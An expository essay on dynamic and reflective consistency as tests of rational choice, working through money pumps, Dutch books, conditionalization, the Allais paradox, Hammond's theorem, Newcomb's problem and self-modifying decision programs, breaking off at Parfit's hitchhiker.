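# Dynamic consistency and reflective consistency as tests of rationality, and what Dutch books and money pumps show about each

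## The two tests, and what Dutch books and money pumps are

Dynamic consistency and reflective consistency are two proposed tests of whether an agent decides rationally. Both come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and what it wants. The textbook theory deals with one choice at a time, but real agents make series of choices, and a series can go wrong even when the agent would defend every choice in it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such failures show, and they argue about it largely using two devices, the money pump and the Dutch book.

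### A series of trades and a pair of bets

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she owns A. Someone offers her C in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts because she prefers C. She then trades C and $1 for B, and B and another $1 for A. She owns A again but is $3 poorer. She endorsed each swap, but she would have refused all three as a single deal, since that would have meant paying $3 to keep A.

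Someone could have a reason to hold preferences like hers. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a defence of such arguments, gives the example of an academic in 1955 who can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. One step up in rank matters more to him than $500, but $1,000 matters more than two steps. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The price also need not be a dollar per swap. If the trader prefers C to A, there should be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay to get C, and any such amount will do.

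A series of trades like this is a money pump. Gustafsson requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, *even though she knew in advance what offers were coming*. Her foresight matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. The three swaps above don't meet this requirement, since a trader who looks ahead can escape them, though perhaps not other series. The argument is aimed at the cycle in her preferences rather than the individual swaps, each of which makes sense on its own given those preferences.

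A Dutch book exploits beliefs in roughly the way a money pump exploits preferences. Philosophers measure belief by credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a man has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth $0.60 to him, so he buys one at that price. He also spends $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. He has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so he loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

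Neither purchase looked bad to him. By his credences, each gave him a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60, so its expected value was zero. If his two credences had each been 0.4, a bookie would have bought the tickets from him, and the man would have collected $0.80 and paid out $1.

The axioms of probability require his credences in rain and no rain to sum to 1, because exactly one of the two must happen. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states the general theorem that any set of betting prices that violates the axioms allows a Dutch book. He also insists on the converse, that prices that obey the axioms do not allow one, which John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. The converse matters because if people who obeyed the axioms were also open to a sure loss, the threat of one would give nobody a reason to obey them.

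On a promising reading, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, the man's credences were already inconsistent and the bets expose this. He could have found the inconsistency by thinking, without betting. The problem can't just be that he will lose money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, he may turn the bets down or never meet a bookie, and a confused bookie could take the other side of both bets and hand him a sure gain.

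Even on that reading, the argument needs a premise to get from "he accepts each ticket" to "he accepts the pair". Hájek calls it the package principle, which says that the value you attach to a collection of bets is the sum of the values you attach to the bets one by one. The principle can fail, since someone stranded without bus fare may care little for either of two small prizes but a great deal for both together. It is easy enough to grant for two tickets on tomorrow's weather bought in the same minute. It is harder to grant when the bets come at different times (a *diachronic* Dutch book), because the agent may learn things or come to want different things in between. The money pump has the same problem, since the trader also takes the offers one after another.

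### Trees, plans and separability

A decision tree shows such a series. Each choice point is a fork, its branches are the agent's options, and every path ends in an outcome. Many trees also have forks where chance or news determines the branch. A *plan* specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent may reach. In the trader's tree, one plan is to accept all three swaps. Another is to refuse every offer, which leaves her with A and all her money.

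*Separability* is the claim that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on past options or branches not taken. At her last choice point, the trader holds B and can have A for a dollar. An hour ago she had A for nothing, but by separability that should not affect her choice. She should simply compare B with A minus a dollar. The two dollars she has already paid are gone either way. Gustafsson assumes separability through most of his book and defends it only near the end, which suggests how much of his argument depends on it.

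Some theorists also use "separability" to mean that an outcome in one state of the world adds the same amount to an option's value whatever the option would have yielded in other states. The usual axiom in this area is *Independence*, the condition that a preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect. If you prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, you should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and staying home to a coin flip between Oslo and staying home. The two ideas are distinct, but people who give up Independence soon face problems in decision trees. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, observe that the debate over dynamic inconsistency has mostly concerned people who dislike risk or ambiguity in ways that expected utility theory rules out, and they extend it to people who care about fairness.

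### Three ways through a tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates sequential decisions with Homer's Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the sirens. He has at most two choices to make. Before departure, he either has the crew tie him to the mast or sails free. If they tie him up, he has no more choices to make and gets home with some humiliation. If he sails free, he hears the song and then chooses whether to go home or stay on the island for good. At departure, he would most like to get home without the ropes, then to get home with them, and least of all to stay. He also knows that the song will make him want to stay.

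A *myopic* chooser takes the option that looks best at each step without predicting its later choices. Myopic Ulysses sees no reason to be tied up, so he sails unbound, hears the song, and stays.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best first step given those predictions. Sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from the island, where he expects to give in to the sirens. He sees that his real choice is between being tied to the mast and a life with the sirens, so he asks to be tied.

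A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because they adopted it. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the Sirens untied, hear their song, and still go home.

| Ulysses | Before departure | At the island | Result, as he ranked it before departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | sails free | stays | worst |
| Sophisticated | has the crew tie him up | no choice left | second best |
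| Resolute | sails free | sails on home | best |

The table's row for resolute Ulysses shows only what resolute choice would achieve if he could manage it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only under certain conditions, and Ulysses doesn't meet them, because the song changes what he wants. The main defenders of resolute choice, Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, were concerned with agents whose preferences violate Independence. The entry also questions what it would mean to choose against your preferences, all things considered, for the sake of an earlier plan. The table does show that the sophisticated and resolute choosers disagree about separability. Sophisticated Ulysses accepts it and so needs the ropes, while resolute Ulysses rejects it, because a decision he made before he set out settles his choice at the island.

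The encyclopedia doesn't distinguish "myopic" from "naive" choosers, but Gustafsson does. His myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. His naive chooser considers all the plans and starts on a good one without asking whether it will later depart from that plan. Ulysses ends up on the island whether he is myopic or naive in Gustafsson's sense.

### The two tests

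An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never endorses, step by step, a sequence of choices that it would reject as a single plan. The cyclic trader fails this test if she is myopic, because she accepts each trade but would reject the whole sequence.

Schwarz (2021) defines dynamic consistency more exactly in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, using two terms. A plan is *choosable* if the agent could rationally pick it in a hypothetical choice among whole plans. It is *implementable* if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan specifies there. Dynamic consistency then means that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable.

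Either half can fail without the other. For the myopic trader, accepting all three swaps is implementable, because each swap looks fine when she gets to it. But it isn't choosable, because refusing them all leaves her with the same A and $3 more. Ulysses would choose to sail free and then go home, but he can't implement that plan. Schwarz treats the second half, from choosable to implementable, as a principle worth examining by itself.

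He would expect the two halves to hold only for an agent that meets three conditions. Its basic desires have to stay the same. It has to update its beliefs by *conditionalization*, which means that on learning E, its new credence in H is its old credence in H given E. And it has to know that it will update this way and will go on choosing rationally. Ulysses fails the first condition, which is a decent reason to blame the song rather than his way of deciding. That reason doesn't apply to the trader, because her preferences are the same at the end as at the beginning.

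An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would see no reason to replace or bind its own way of deciding, were it able to do so at no cost. The agent is now judging its rule of choice, rather than a sequence of choices as in the test of dynamic consistency. Sophisticated Ulysses fails this test. He does as well as he can with the mind he expects to have at the island, but he would take a mind that sticks to its plans if he were offered one at no cost.

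That offer is mostly imaginary for human beings, but less so for computer programs, which some of the people who care about the test have had in mind. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post, puts the reader in the place of a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and all its memories, and that must choose an output. Such an agent could well have the option of rewriting its code.

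An agent that fails one test often fails the other, since an agent that foresees abandoning a plan it now favours has a motive to restrict its later choices. But reflective consistency, which asks whether an agent would keep its way of deciding, can be tested even when the agent faces only one decision and there is no sequence of choices to evaluate together.

The *Reflection principle* is Bas van Fraassen's rule that your present credence should match your expected future credence. If you expect that by tomorrow you will, on average, be 70 per cent confident of rain, you should be 70 per cent confident now. Despite its name, the principle has little to do with either test. It concerns only belief, so an agent could obey it and still wish for a different way of making decisions. Van Fraassen defended it with a diachronic Dutch book, though *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) denies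 that breaking the rule exposes anyone to a sure loss.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which an agent has reason to bind itself, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes it as follows. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. It has already made its prediction and gone.

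| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose expected effects are best. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. So a CDT agent takes both.

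*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that you do it. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Given that you take one box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So an EDT agent takes one box.

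If that makes EDT look like the obvious winner, consider a case that Yudkowsky puts beside it. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't (90 per cent against 10). The reason is a gene that causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Chewing actually protects: among carriers of the gene 89 per cent of chewers die and 99 per cent of abstainers, and among everyone else 8 per cent and 11 per cent. A CDT agent chews. An EDT agent seems to be stuck with abstaining, because learning that you chew gum is bad news about your genes. (Some defenders of EDT deny that it has this consequence.)

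The test of reflective consistency separates the two cases. Suppose a CDT agent can irrevocably resolve, *before* the prediction, to take only the opaque box. The resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in, so by its own standard the agent should make it, and so bind itself against the choice it would otherwise make later. It has no such reason to resolve not to chew gum, because the resolution wouldn't change its genes. Whether Newcomb's problem also counts against the agent's dynamic consistency depends on where the decision tree begins. A tree that begins after the prediction contains a single choice and no earlier plan for it to conflict with, whereas one that begins earlier includes a plan the agent would have preferred to the choice it later makes.

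### What is in dispute

Sophisticated Ulysses and the CDT agent each make what they see as the best available choice at the time, but each would have liked to be a different sort of chooser. There are four positions on whether this makes them irrational or only puts them in a bad situation, and on what showing that they lose money adds to the case against them.

- *Dynamic consistency is the basic test.* Steps that don't add up to an acceptable plan are the mark of irrationality, and the economist Peter Hammond built an argument for expected utility theory on this idea.
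- *Reflective consistency is the basic test.* A rational way of deciding is one that an agent would keep on examining it, and Yudkowsky argues that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would, on a large class of problems, choose to imitate a different kind of agent.
- *Resolute choice.* A rational agent can adopt the best plan and then carry it out, as McClennen held, so it has no need to buy ropes.
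- *Time-slice rationality.* Rational requirements apply to an agent at a moment and never across moments. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, accordingly rejects money-pump and diachronic Dutch book arguments, and DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden's later work to deny that dynamic consistency is a requirement of rationality at all.

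## The case for dynamic consistency as the basic test

An agent that faces a series of choices can plan in advance what to do at each one. If it judges one plan best and then does something else, it has failed by its own standards. This is the core of the case for dynamic consistency. Part of its appeal is that it assumes little about what is worth wanting, because the agent is judged against its own plan.

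When people change their minds for good reasons, it is usually because they have learned something. A plan, as defined here, already allows for news, since it specifies one choice if the news is good and another if it is bad. An agent who then learns that the news is bad has learned nothing the plan left out. The questions "What shall I do if the news is bad?" and "What shall I do, now that the news is bad?" seem to be the same, so an agent who answers them differently, with unchanged desires, has apparently got one of them wrong. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the problem to Robert Strotz's 1956 work on a consumer who picks the best spending plan and later departs from it, although his means and desires turn out just as he expected.

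On this view, the fault is the conflict between an agent's plan and the steps it takes, and the sure loss in a Dutch book or a money pump is a symptom of that conflict. An agent that never meets a bookie can have the same fault without losing any money.

### The Lewis-Teller book

The best-known argument of this kind defends conditionalization as a rule for updating beliefs. David Lewis wrote it as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published the argument the following year with full credit to Lewis, and Lewis later published the handout itself as *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999).

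Suppose a woman is thinking about tomorrow's horse race. Her credence that it will rain overnight (E) is 0.5. Her credence that a certain horse will win (H), given that it rains, is 0.6. So her credence that it will rain *and* the horse will win is 0.3. If she conditionalizes, she will wake up to rain and have credence 0.6 in the horse. But she plans to have credence 0.5 instead, and the bookie knows it. He sells her three tickets tonight, each at a price she considers fair:

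- $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the horse wins
- $0.30 for a ticket that pays $0.60 if it stays dry
- $0.05 for a ticket that pays $0.10 if it rains

The two $0.30 tickets together make a *conditional bet*. She has paid $0.60 for a $1 ticket on the horse, and she gets her money back if it doesn't rain. The $0.05 ticket is a side bet on rain.

If it stays dry, the bookie does nothing more. If it rains, he buys back her bet on the horse by paying her $0.50, which is now her fair price, for a $1 ticket. If the horse wins, she collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on the other.

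| Transaction | Dry | Rain, horse wins | Rain, horse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "$1 if rain and the horse wins" for $0.30 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Buys "$0.60 if dry" for $0.30 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Buys "$0.10 if rain" for $0.05 | −$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| After rain, sells "$1 if the horse wins" for $0.50 | no sale | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| **Total** | **−$0.05** | **−$0.05** | **−$0.05** |

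This example gives a general formula for her loss. Let d be the gap between her credence in H given E and the credence in H she plans to have on learning E. Here d is 0.1. The side bet pays d if E is true and costs d × P(E). If E is false, the bookie refunds the conditional bet and she loses the price of the side bet. If E is true, she loses d on the buy-back but collects d on the side bet, so she again loses the price of the side bet. Either way she loses d × P(E), or 0.1 × 0.5 = $0.05. If she plans to raise her credence too far rather than too little, the bookie takes the other side of every transaction.

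Lewis's own version has no side bet. She loses $0.10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so she risks a loss with no chance of gain. That was enough for Lewis, because he objected to her contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction rather than to the lost money. She could make the conditional bet tonight, or arrange to buy a ticket on the horse in the morning if it has rained. Both give her the same ticket in the same circumstances. If it rains, that ticket is worth $0.60 by tonight's credences and $0.50 by the credences she plans to have in the morning.

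The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* finds this less like a plain inconsistency than breaking the axioms of probability is. The man with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain had two prices at the same time that could not both be right. The woman has a conditional credence of 0.6 now and will have a credence of 0.5 later. But she already plans to adopt the 0.5, and the entry allows that the Dutch book may reveal a defect in a state of mind that includes such a plan.

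### What the bookie has to know

The bookie can't set up the book unless he knows which way she will depart from conditionalization. If he doesn't know whether her credence in the horse will be above or below 0.6, he can't tell whether to buy or sell tonight. Gilbert Harman and a Princeton student, D. Kaplan, both made this point, and Lewis granted it. He replied that someone who can't tell in advance how an experience would change her beliefs is irrational in a different way. That reply is weaker than his main argument, because it doesn't rest on her valuing one transaction in two ways. It also sets a demanding standard, since hardly anyone could say how they would respond to most of the experiences they might have.

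*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states conditionalization as a norm on plans: if you know your evidence will be one of several mutually exclusive propositions, you should *plan* to conditionalize on whichever it is. A woman who plans at night to conditionalize and doesn't do so in the morning has not broken this norm, and no bookie could have arranged a sure loss for her the night before. The Dutch book therefore counts against having a bad plan but not against abandoning a good one. A defender of dynamic consistency also needs the argument that the plan and the later choice answer the same question.

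Lewis also required that the bookie learn no more than the agent does. If he can exploit her only because he saw something she didn't, that doesn't show she is irrational. This requirement is also why the rule tells her to conditionalize on everything she learns between the two times.

### Why a conditionalizer is safe

Brian Skyrms proved the converse theorem in 1987, showing that nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book against an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the axioms of probability. As Rescorla explains in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, this theorem and Lewis's both assume that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a finite *partition* (a set of mutually exclusive propositions that cover every possibility) and gives each proposition in it a credence above zero. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific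 Discovery* (2021) states the result for a bettor who has announced her updating rule and faces a finite number of bets.

If a conditionalizer accepts a bet after learning E, the bet must have an expected value of at least zero by her new credences. These are her old credences given E, so the arrangement "take this bet if E turns out true" had an expected value of at least zero by her old credences. The same goes for any bet she accepted at the start, so all her bets together have an expected value of at least zero by her original credences. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so she can't have accepted one.

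The partition matters because conditionalizers can themselves face a Dutch book when the things they might learn overlap, a result the encyclopedia credits to J. Dmitri Gallow (2019). Suppose a woman is sure that tomorrow will bring rain, wind or both, and considers "rain only", "wind only" and "both" equally likely. She knows that she will hear of exactly one of the two. Her credence in "both" is 1/3 tonight, and conditionalizing on either rain or wind will raise it to 1/2. So a bookie can buy a ticket from her tonight for $0.33 that pays $1 if "both" is true, then sell it back tomorrow for $0.50, for a sure profit of $0.17. A defender of Lewis can say that her real evidence is "I heard about rain", which does exclude "I heard about wind". Gallow thinks there may be cases where this reply is not available.

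Rescorla deals with another gap, which arises when P(E) is zero. Then d × P(E) is zero too, whatever the agent plans to believe on learning E. This can happen with ordinary evidence, since on the standard mathematics a continuous quantity such as the mass of a star has probability zero of taking almost any exact value. Rescorla proves both theorems for a more general rule that covers such evidence. He says the theorems do not by themselves show that the rule is epistemically privileged, since being open to a loss is a practical defect and may not be a defect in one's beliefs.

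### Consistency, Bayesian updating and arbitrage

Economists make the link to dynamic consistency explicit. In the model of Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, an agent watches a sequence of results, such as coin flips, and after each one has credences about the rest. It accepts any bet whose expected monetary value is at least zero, and it never gives zero credence to a sequence that is still possible. Weinstein proves that three descriptions then pick out exactly the same agents:

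- agents that always update by Bayes's rule, which here means conditionalization
- agents against whom nobody can make a Dutch book (economists call such a book an *arbitrage*)
- agents that never accept a bet at one time and reject it at another, where the bet pays nothing unless events reach the later point

The last condition is dynamic consistency applied to bets. Weinstein doesn't claim that the core of the result is new, and credits David Freedman and Roger Purves with a 1969 version.

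The woman at the races illustrates the proof. Tonight she thinks the odds are 3 to 2 that the horse will win if it rains, but if it does rain, she will think them even in the morning. Tonight she'll accept a bet that wins her $1 if it rains and the horse wins, and loses her $1.50 if it rains and the horse loses. After rain she'll accept an even bet of $1 against the horse. She breaks even if it stays dry or the horse wins in the rain, and loses $0.50 if the horse loses in the rain. The bookie can then add a small bet that spreads the loss over every case. This step requires her to give every case some credence, which is why Weinstein assumes that she does.

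Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, start from the agent's possible later credences and ask which earlier credences would fit them. The agent avoids a money pump if and only if the earlier credences are a weighted average of the later ones. The woman's credences tonight are not such an average. After rain she will consider a win and a loss equally likely, and after a dry night she will rule out both rainy cases. Any average of the two therefore gives "rain and a win" the same credence as "rain and a loss", but tonight she gives them 0.3 and 0.2. She could repair this by changing either what she plans to believe in the morning or what she believes tonight, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Neither set of credences is wrong by itself, which fits the view that consistency over time is a separate requirement.

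### How much an inconsistent agent can lose

Weinstein proved the equivalence as a step towards defending people who occasionally break Bayes's rule. Suppose a man is certain that a coin is fair. If he follows Bayes's rule, he will still consider heads and tails equally likely on the next flip after seeing 100 heads in a row. If he had started out unsure of the coin's bias, the 100 heads would persuade him that it has two heads. But if the flips had alternated perfectly between heads and tails, he would have become ever more confident that he had an ordinary fair coin. He can't list every pattern in advance, so he may want to throw out his model when the data make it look silly.

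Being willing to abandon his model exposes him to only a modest sure loss. If his initial credence that he will ever abandon it is 5 per cent, and he never stands to lose more than $100 on the bets he makes afterwards, nobody can make a Dutch book against him that takes more than $5 for certain. By his initial credences, his bets before the change have an expected value of at least zero, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that he makes the later bets, which can lose him at most $100. The expected value of all his bets is therefore at least −$5, and a sure loss of more than $5 would make it lower than that. The 5 per cent has to be the chance that he *ever* abandons the model. Any particular sequence of 100 flips is very improbable, so if he treated every improbable sequence as grounds for a new model, he would be certain to change it.

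Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, give a different measure, designed for machine-learning models that only approximately follow Bayes's rule when they update. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability the model gives an event now and the probability it expects to give it after updating. If there is a cap on what the bettor can owe, the largest share of its starting wealth that it can be made to lose for certain is D/(1 + D). Suppose the woman has credence 0.2 that her horse will win if the weather stays dry, and will keep to that. Her credence tonight that it wins is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, while her expected credence in the morning is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. So D is 0.05, and a bookie can be certain of taking at most about 4.8 per cent of her money.

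These results help the view by making inconsistency a matter of degree, but they also make it harder to hold that consistency should override everything else. In the experiments of Reason and colleagues, incoherence often changed which data a model collected, but how much harm the change did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Weinstein's man with the alternating coin would be foolish to keep a bad model to avoid a $5 Dutch book that nobody is offering.

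### Noisy evidence

In Lewis's argument, the agent bets on propositions that its evidence can rule out. In much of economics, the evidence is noisier. A medical test, for example, makes an illness more or less likely without settling whether the patient has it. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani extend the theorem to such cases. The agent bets only on the underlying state (ill or well), and the bookie can offer a different bet after each possible signal. They find that the agent is safe from a sure loss if and only if it updates by Bayes's rule whenever the rule applies. An agent that does so is safe even if it is badly wrong about how reliable the test is.

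They then consider a weaker kind of Dutch book, in which the agent may win on a given occasion but loses on average in every state. To avoid this, the agent must also be right about how likely each signal is in each state. It needs a ranked series of priors as well, so that it still has a prior to use after seeing evidence it had thought impossible. One of their examples is a version of the Monty Hall game. Suppose the host assigns a contestant one of three doors at random, then opens another door that he knows is empty. The contestant thinks the prize is equally likely to be behind either closed door, so she pays $0.45 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is behind hers. In fact her door has the prize one time in three, so she loses about $0.12 on average, wherever the prize is.

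She may be perfectly consistent over time, in that she later believes exactly what she planned to believe, but she is wrong about how the host behaves. A defender of dynamic consistency can accept this, since a basic test of rationality need not catch every mistake. But it means that someone can pass the test and still be steadily exploited for money.

### The Allais tree

Preferences can produce the same conflict between what an agent plans and what she later chooses, even when her beliefs are coherent. Lotito reports a 1968 example from Howard Raiffa. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and an agent will draw one at nine o'clock. If it is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

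Before the draw, she compares two plans. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.11 × 10/11 = 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure money gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The gamble's prize is five times as large and her chance of winning it is only one percentage point lower, so she plans to gamble. Then she draws a white ball. She can now have $1 million for certain, while the gamble might leave her with nothing, so she takes the million. She has learned only that the ball was white, and her plan already said what to do in that case.

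Her preferences are a form of the *Allais paradox*, a pattern that many people show in experiments, and they break the Independence axiom. Expected utility theory rules them out, as a little algebra shows. If she prefers the sure million to the gamble, then

u($1M) > (10/11) × u($5M) + (1/11) × u($0).

Multiply both sides by 0.11 and add 0.89 × u($0) to each:

0.11 × u($1M) + 0.89 × u($0) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.90 × u($0).

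The left side is the plan to take the million and the right side is the plan to gamble. So an agent that maximizes expected utility and would take the million on arrival also plans to take it.

Taking the gamble once she has drawn a white ball would not make her consistent if she has the usual Allais preferences. Suppose an orange ball also paid $1 million. Most people would then plan to take the sure money after a white ball, because that plan guarantees them $1 million whatever they draw. So her plan for a white ball depends on what an orange ball would have paid. If she considers only what is still possible after drawing a white ball, she faces the same choice in both versions and makes the same decision. Whichever she chooses, she contradicts one of her two plans. Lotito credits this form of the argument to Mark Machina, who drew a different conclusion from it than Raiffa did.

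A trader can charge the agent for the reversal. She starts with the sure million as the default after a white ball. Before the draw, she pays a cent to change the default to the gamble. If the ball is white, she pays another cent to change it back. She ends up two cents poorer if the ball is white and one cent poorer if it isn't, and gets nothing in return. This works if she is myopic, but an agent who foresaw the second payment would have no reason to make the first.

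### From plans to Independence

Raiffa asked two questions of anyone tempted by the Allais preferences. First, if you have drawn a white ball, does your choice between the million and the gamble depend on what an orange ball would have paid? Second, if someone asked you five minutes before the draw what you would choose after a white ball, would your answer differ from your later choice?

Most people want to answer no to both questions, but together these answers commit them to Independence. Answering no to the question about the orange prize amounts to accepting separability, so the later choice doesn't depend on that prize. The announcement must also match the later choice, because answering no to the question about the announcement amounts to accepting dynamic consistency. The announcement therefore can't depend on the orange prize either, as Independence requires.

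The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a general theorem. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts from norms of behaviour for decision trees, which may include chance forks with known probabilities and forks that depend on uncertain states of the world. He needs these premises:

- *Consistency in subtrees.* What the norm prescribes from some point in a tree onwards is what it would prescribe if the tree began there.
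- *Consequentialism.* Which consequences the agent ends up choosing depends on the consequences available, and not on the shape of the tree that offers them.
- *Continuity.* He adds this only for the last step, from Independence to expected utility. Roughly, tiny changes in probability shouldn't cause sudden jumps in choice.

The derivation of Independence compares two trees. In one, the agent commits before the draw, either to "the million if white, nothing if orange" or to "the gamble if white, nothing if orange". In the other, the draw comes first and the agent chooses only if the ball is white. Both trees offer the same two sets of prospects, so by consequentialism the agent should reach the same result in both. By consistency in subtrees, the agent chooses after a white ball as it would if someone offered it the million or the gamble outright. So it prefers the mixture with the million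 if and only if it prefers the million to the gamble. The same reasoning works for any pair of prospects and any third prospect mixed with them.

The premises also rule out cycles like those of the trader who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Offered all three at once, she has to take one. Suppose she takes A. Now suppose she first chooses between taking B and going on to a choice between A and C. By consequentialism she again ends up with A, so she must pick A over C at the second choice. Then, by consistency in subtrees, she picks A over C when they are the only options from the start, although she prefers C. The same argument works if she takes B or C. Hammond concludes that behaviour which meets his conditions must reveal a consistent ranking of the options and obey Independence, and that with continuity it must maximize expected utility.

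The argument assumes more than that plans and steps should agree. Its premise of consistency in subtrees also says that an agent partway through a tree should choose as if the tree had started there, regardless of the branches she didn't take and the risks she has already run. The premise therefore includes separability.

### Inconsistency without loss, and consistency without expected utility

A defender of dynamic consistency has to concede that violating it doesn't always lead to a sure loss. If nobody charges the Allais agent for changing her mind, she ends up with a million dollars instead of a gamble that might have paid five million or nothing. Her plan would have left her better off in some cases and worse off in others, so she has no sure loss. The woman who surprises herself by failing to conditionalize doesn't face one either, nor does an agent who plans an odd response to evidence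 to which she gives zero credence.

So if these agents are irrational, the money can't be the reason. A defender of dynamic consistency has to say that they gave two answers to one question. This is convincing in Lewis's case of the ticket with two prices, where both answers concern the same thing, but less convincing for the Allais agent. Before the draw she compared a 10 per cent chance with an 11 per cent chance, and after it a near-certainty with a certainty. Someone who thinks certainty has a value of its own can deny that these are the same question.

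Dynamic consistency alone doesn't lead to expected utility either. Machina describes agents who, after drawing a white ball, still treat the 89 per cent chance of getting nothing as part of the prospect they are choosing. They have run that risk, and they don't regard it as irrelevant just because it is over. Such an agent plans to gamble and then does, so she is dynamically consistent, but she still violates Independence because she answers yes to Raiffa's question about the orange prize. Anyone who uses the Allais tree against her preferences therefore needs an independent defence of separability.

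## The case for reflective consistency as the basic test

Hammond compares what an agent does at each step with what it planned to do. On the rival view, an agent decides badly by its own standards if it would replace its way of deciding when it could do so without losing anything by the change, whether or not anyone ever takes its money.

The main defenders of this view are Yudkowsky, Wei Dai (in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*), and Soares and Fallenstein (in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2014). All are interested in programs that can rewrite themselves.

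### A rule that recommends its own replacement

To illustrate the problem, Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that someone is about to copy. The program and its copy will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none.

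Suppose the program follows CDT. After the copying, nothing it does can affect the copy's move. If p is the chance that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so the program defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

Before the copying, however, the program can rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, and the copy will inherit the change. The rewrite *causes* both programs to cooperate, so by CDT's own standard it is worth 2 points rather than 1. An agent that follows CDT before the copying should therefore stop following it. Soares and Fallenstein call such a theory "unstable under reflection". No one exploits the two programs, and the points they miss don't go to anyone else.

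A program that can edit its own code has to use its current decision rule to evaluate doing so, along with its other options. If the rule ranks a rewrite highest, the program makes it. So a program built to use CDT may soon stop using it.

Predictors are also less far-fetched when the agent is a program, since anyone who has its code may be able to work out what it will do. The prediction needn't be perfect for cooperation to score higher. If the copy matched the program's move only 90 per cent of the time, programs that cooperate would average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, while programs that defect would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

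The CDT program could escape by binding itself early enough. But Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that precommitment is a second-best solution with real drawbacks. The agent has to see the problem coming, find a way to bind itself, and give up whatever that requires. Yudkowsky writes that "rational agents do not go around helplessly wishing they were less rational", and an agent whose ordinary way of deciding already gave the right answer would not need to precommit.

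### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which both CDT and EDT agents have reason to wish they decided differently. In one version, a man stranded in the desert will soon die of thirst. A driver offers to take him to town for $1,000, which he can pay only after they arrive. She cares only about the money, and she can tell from his face whether he will pay.

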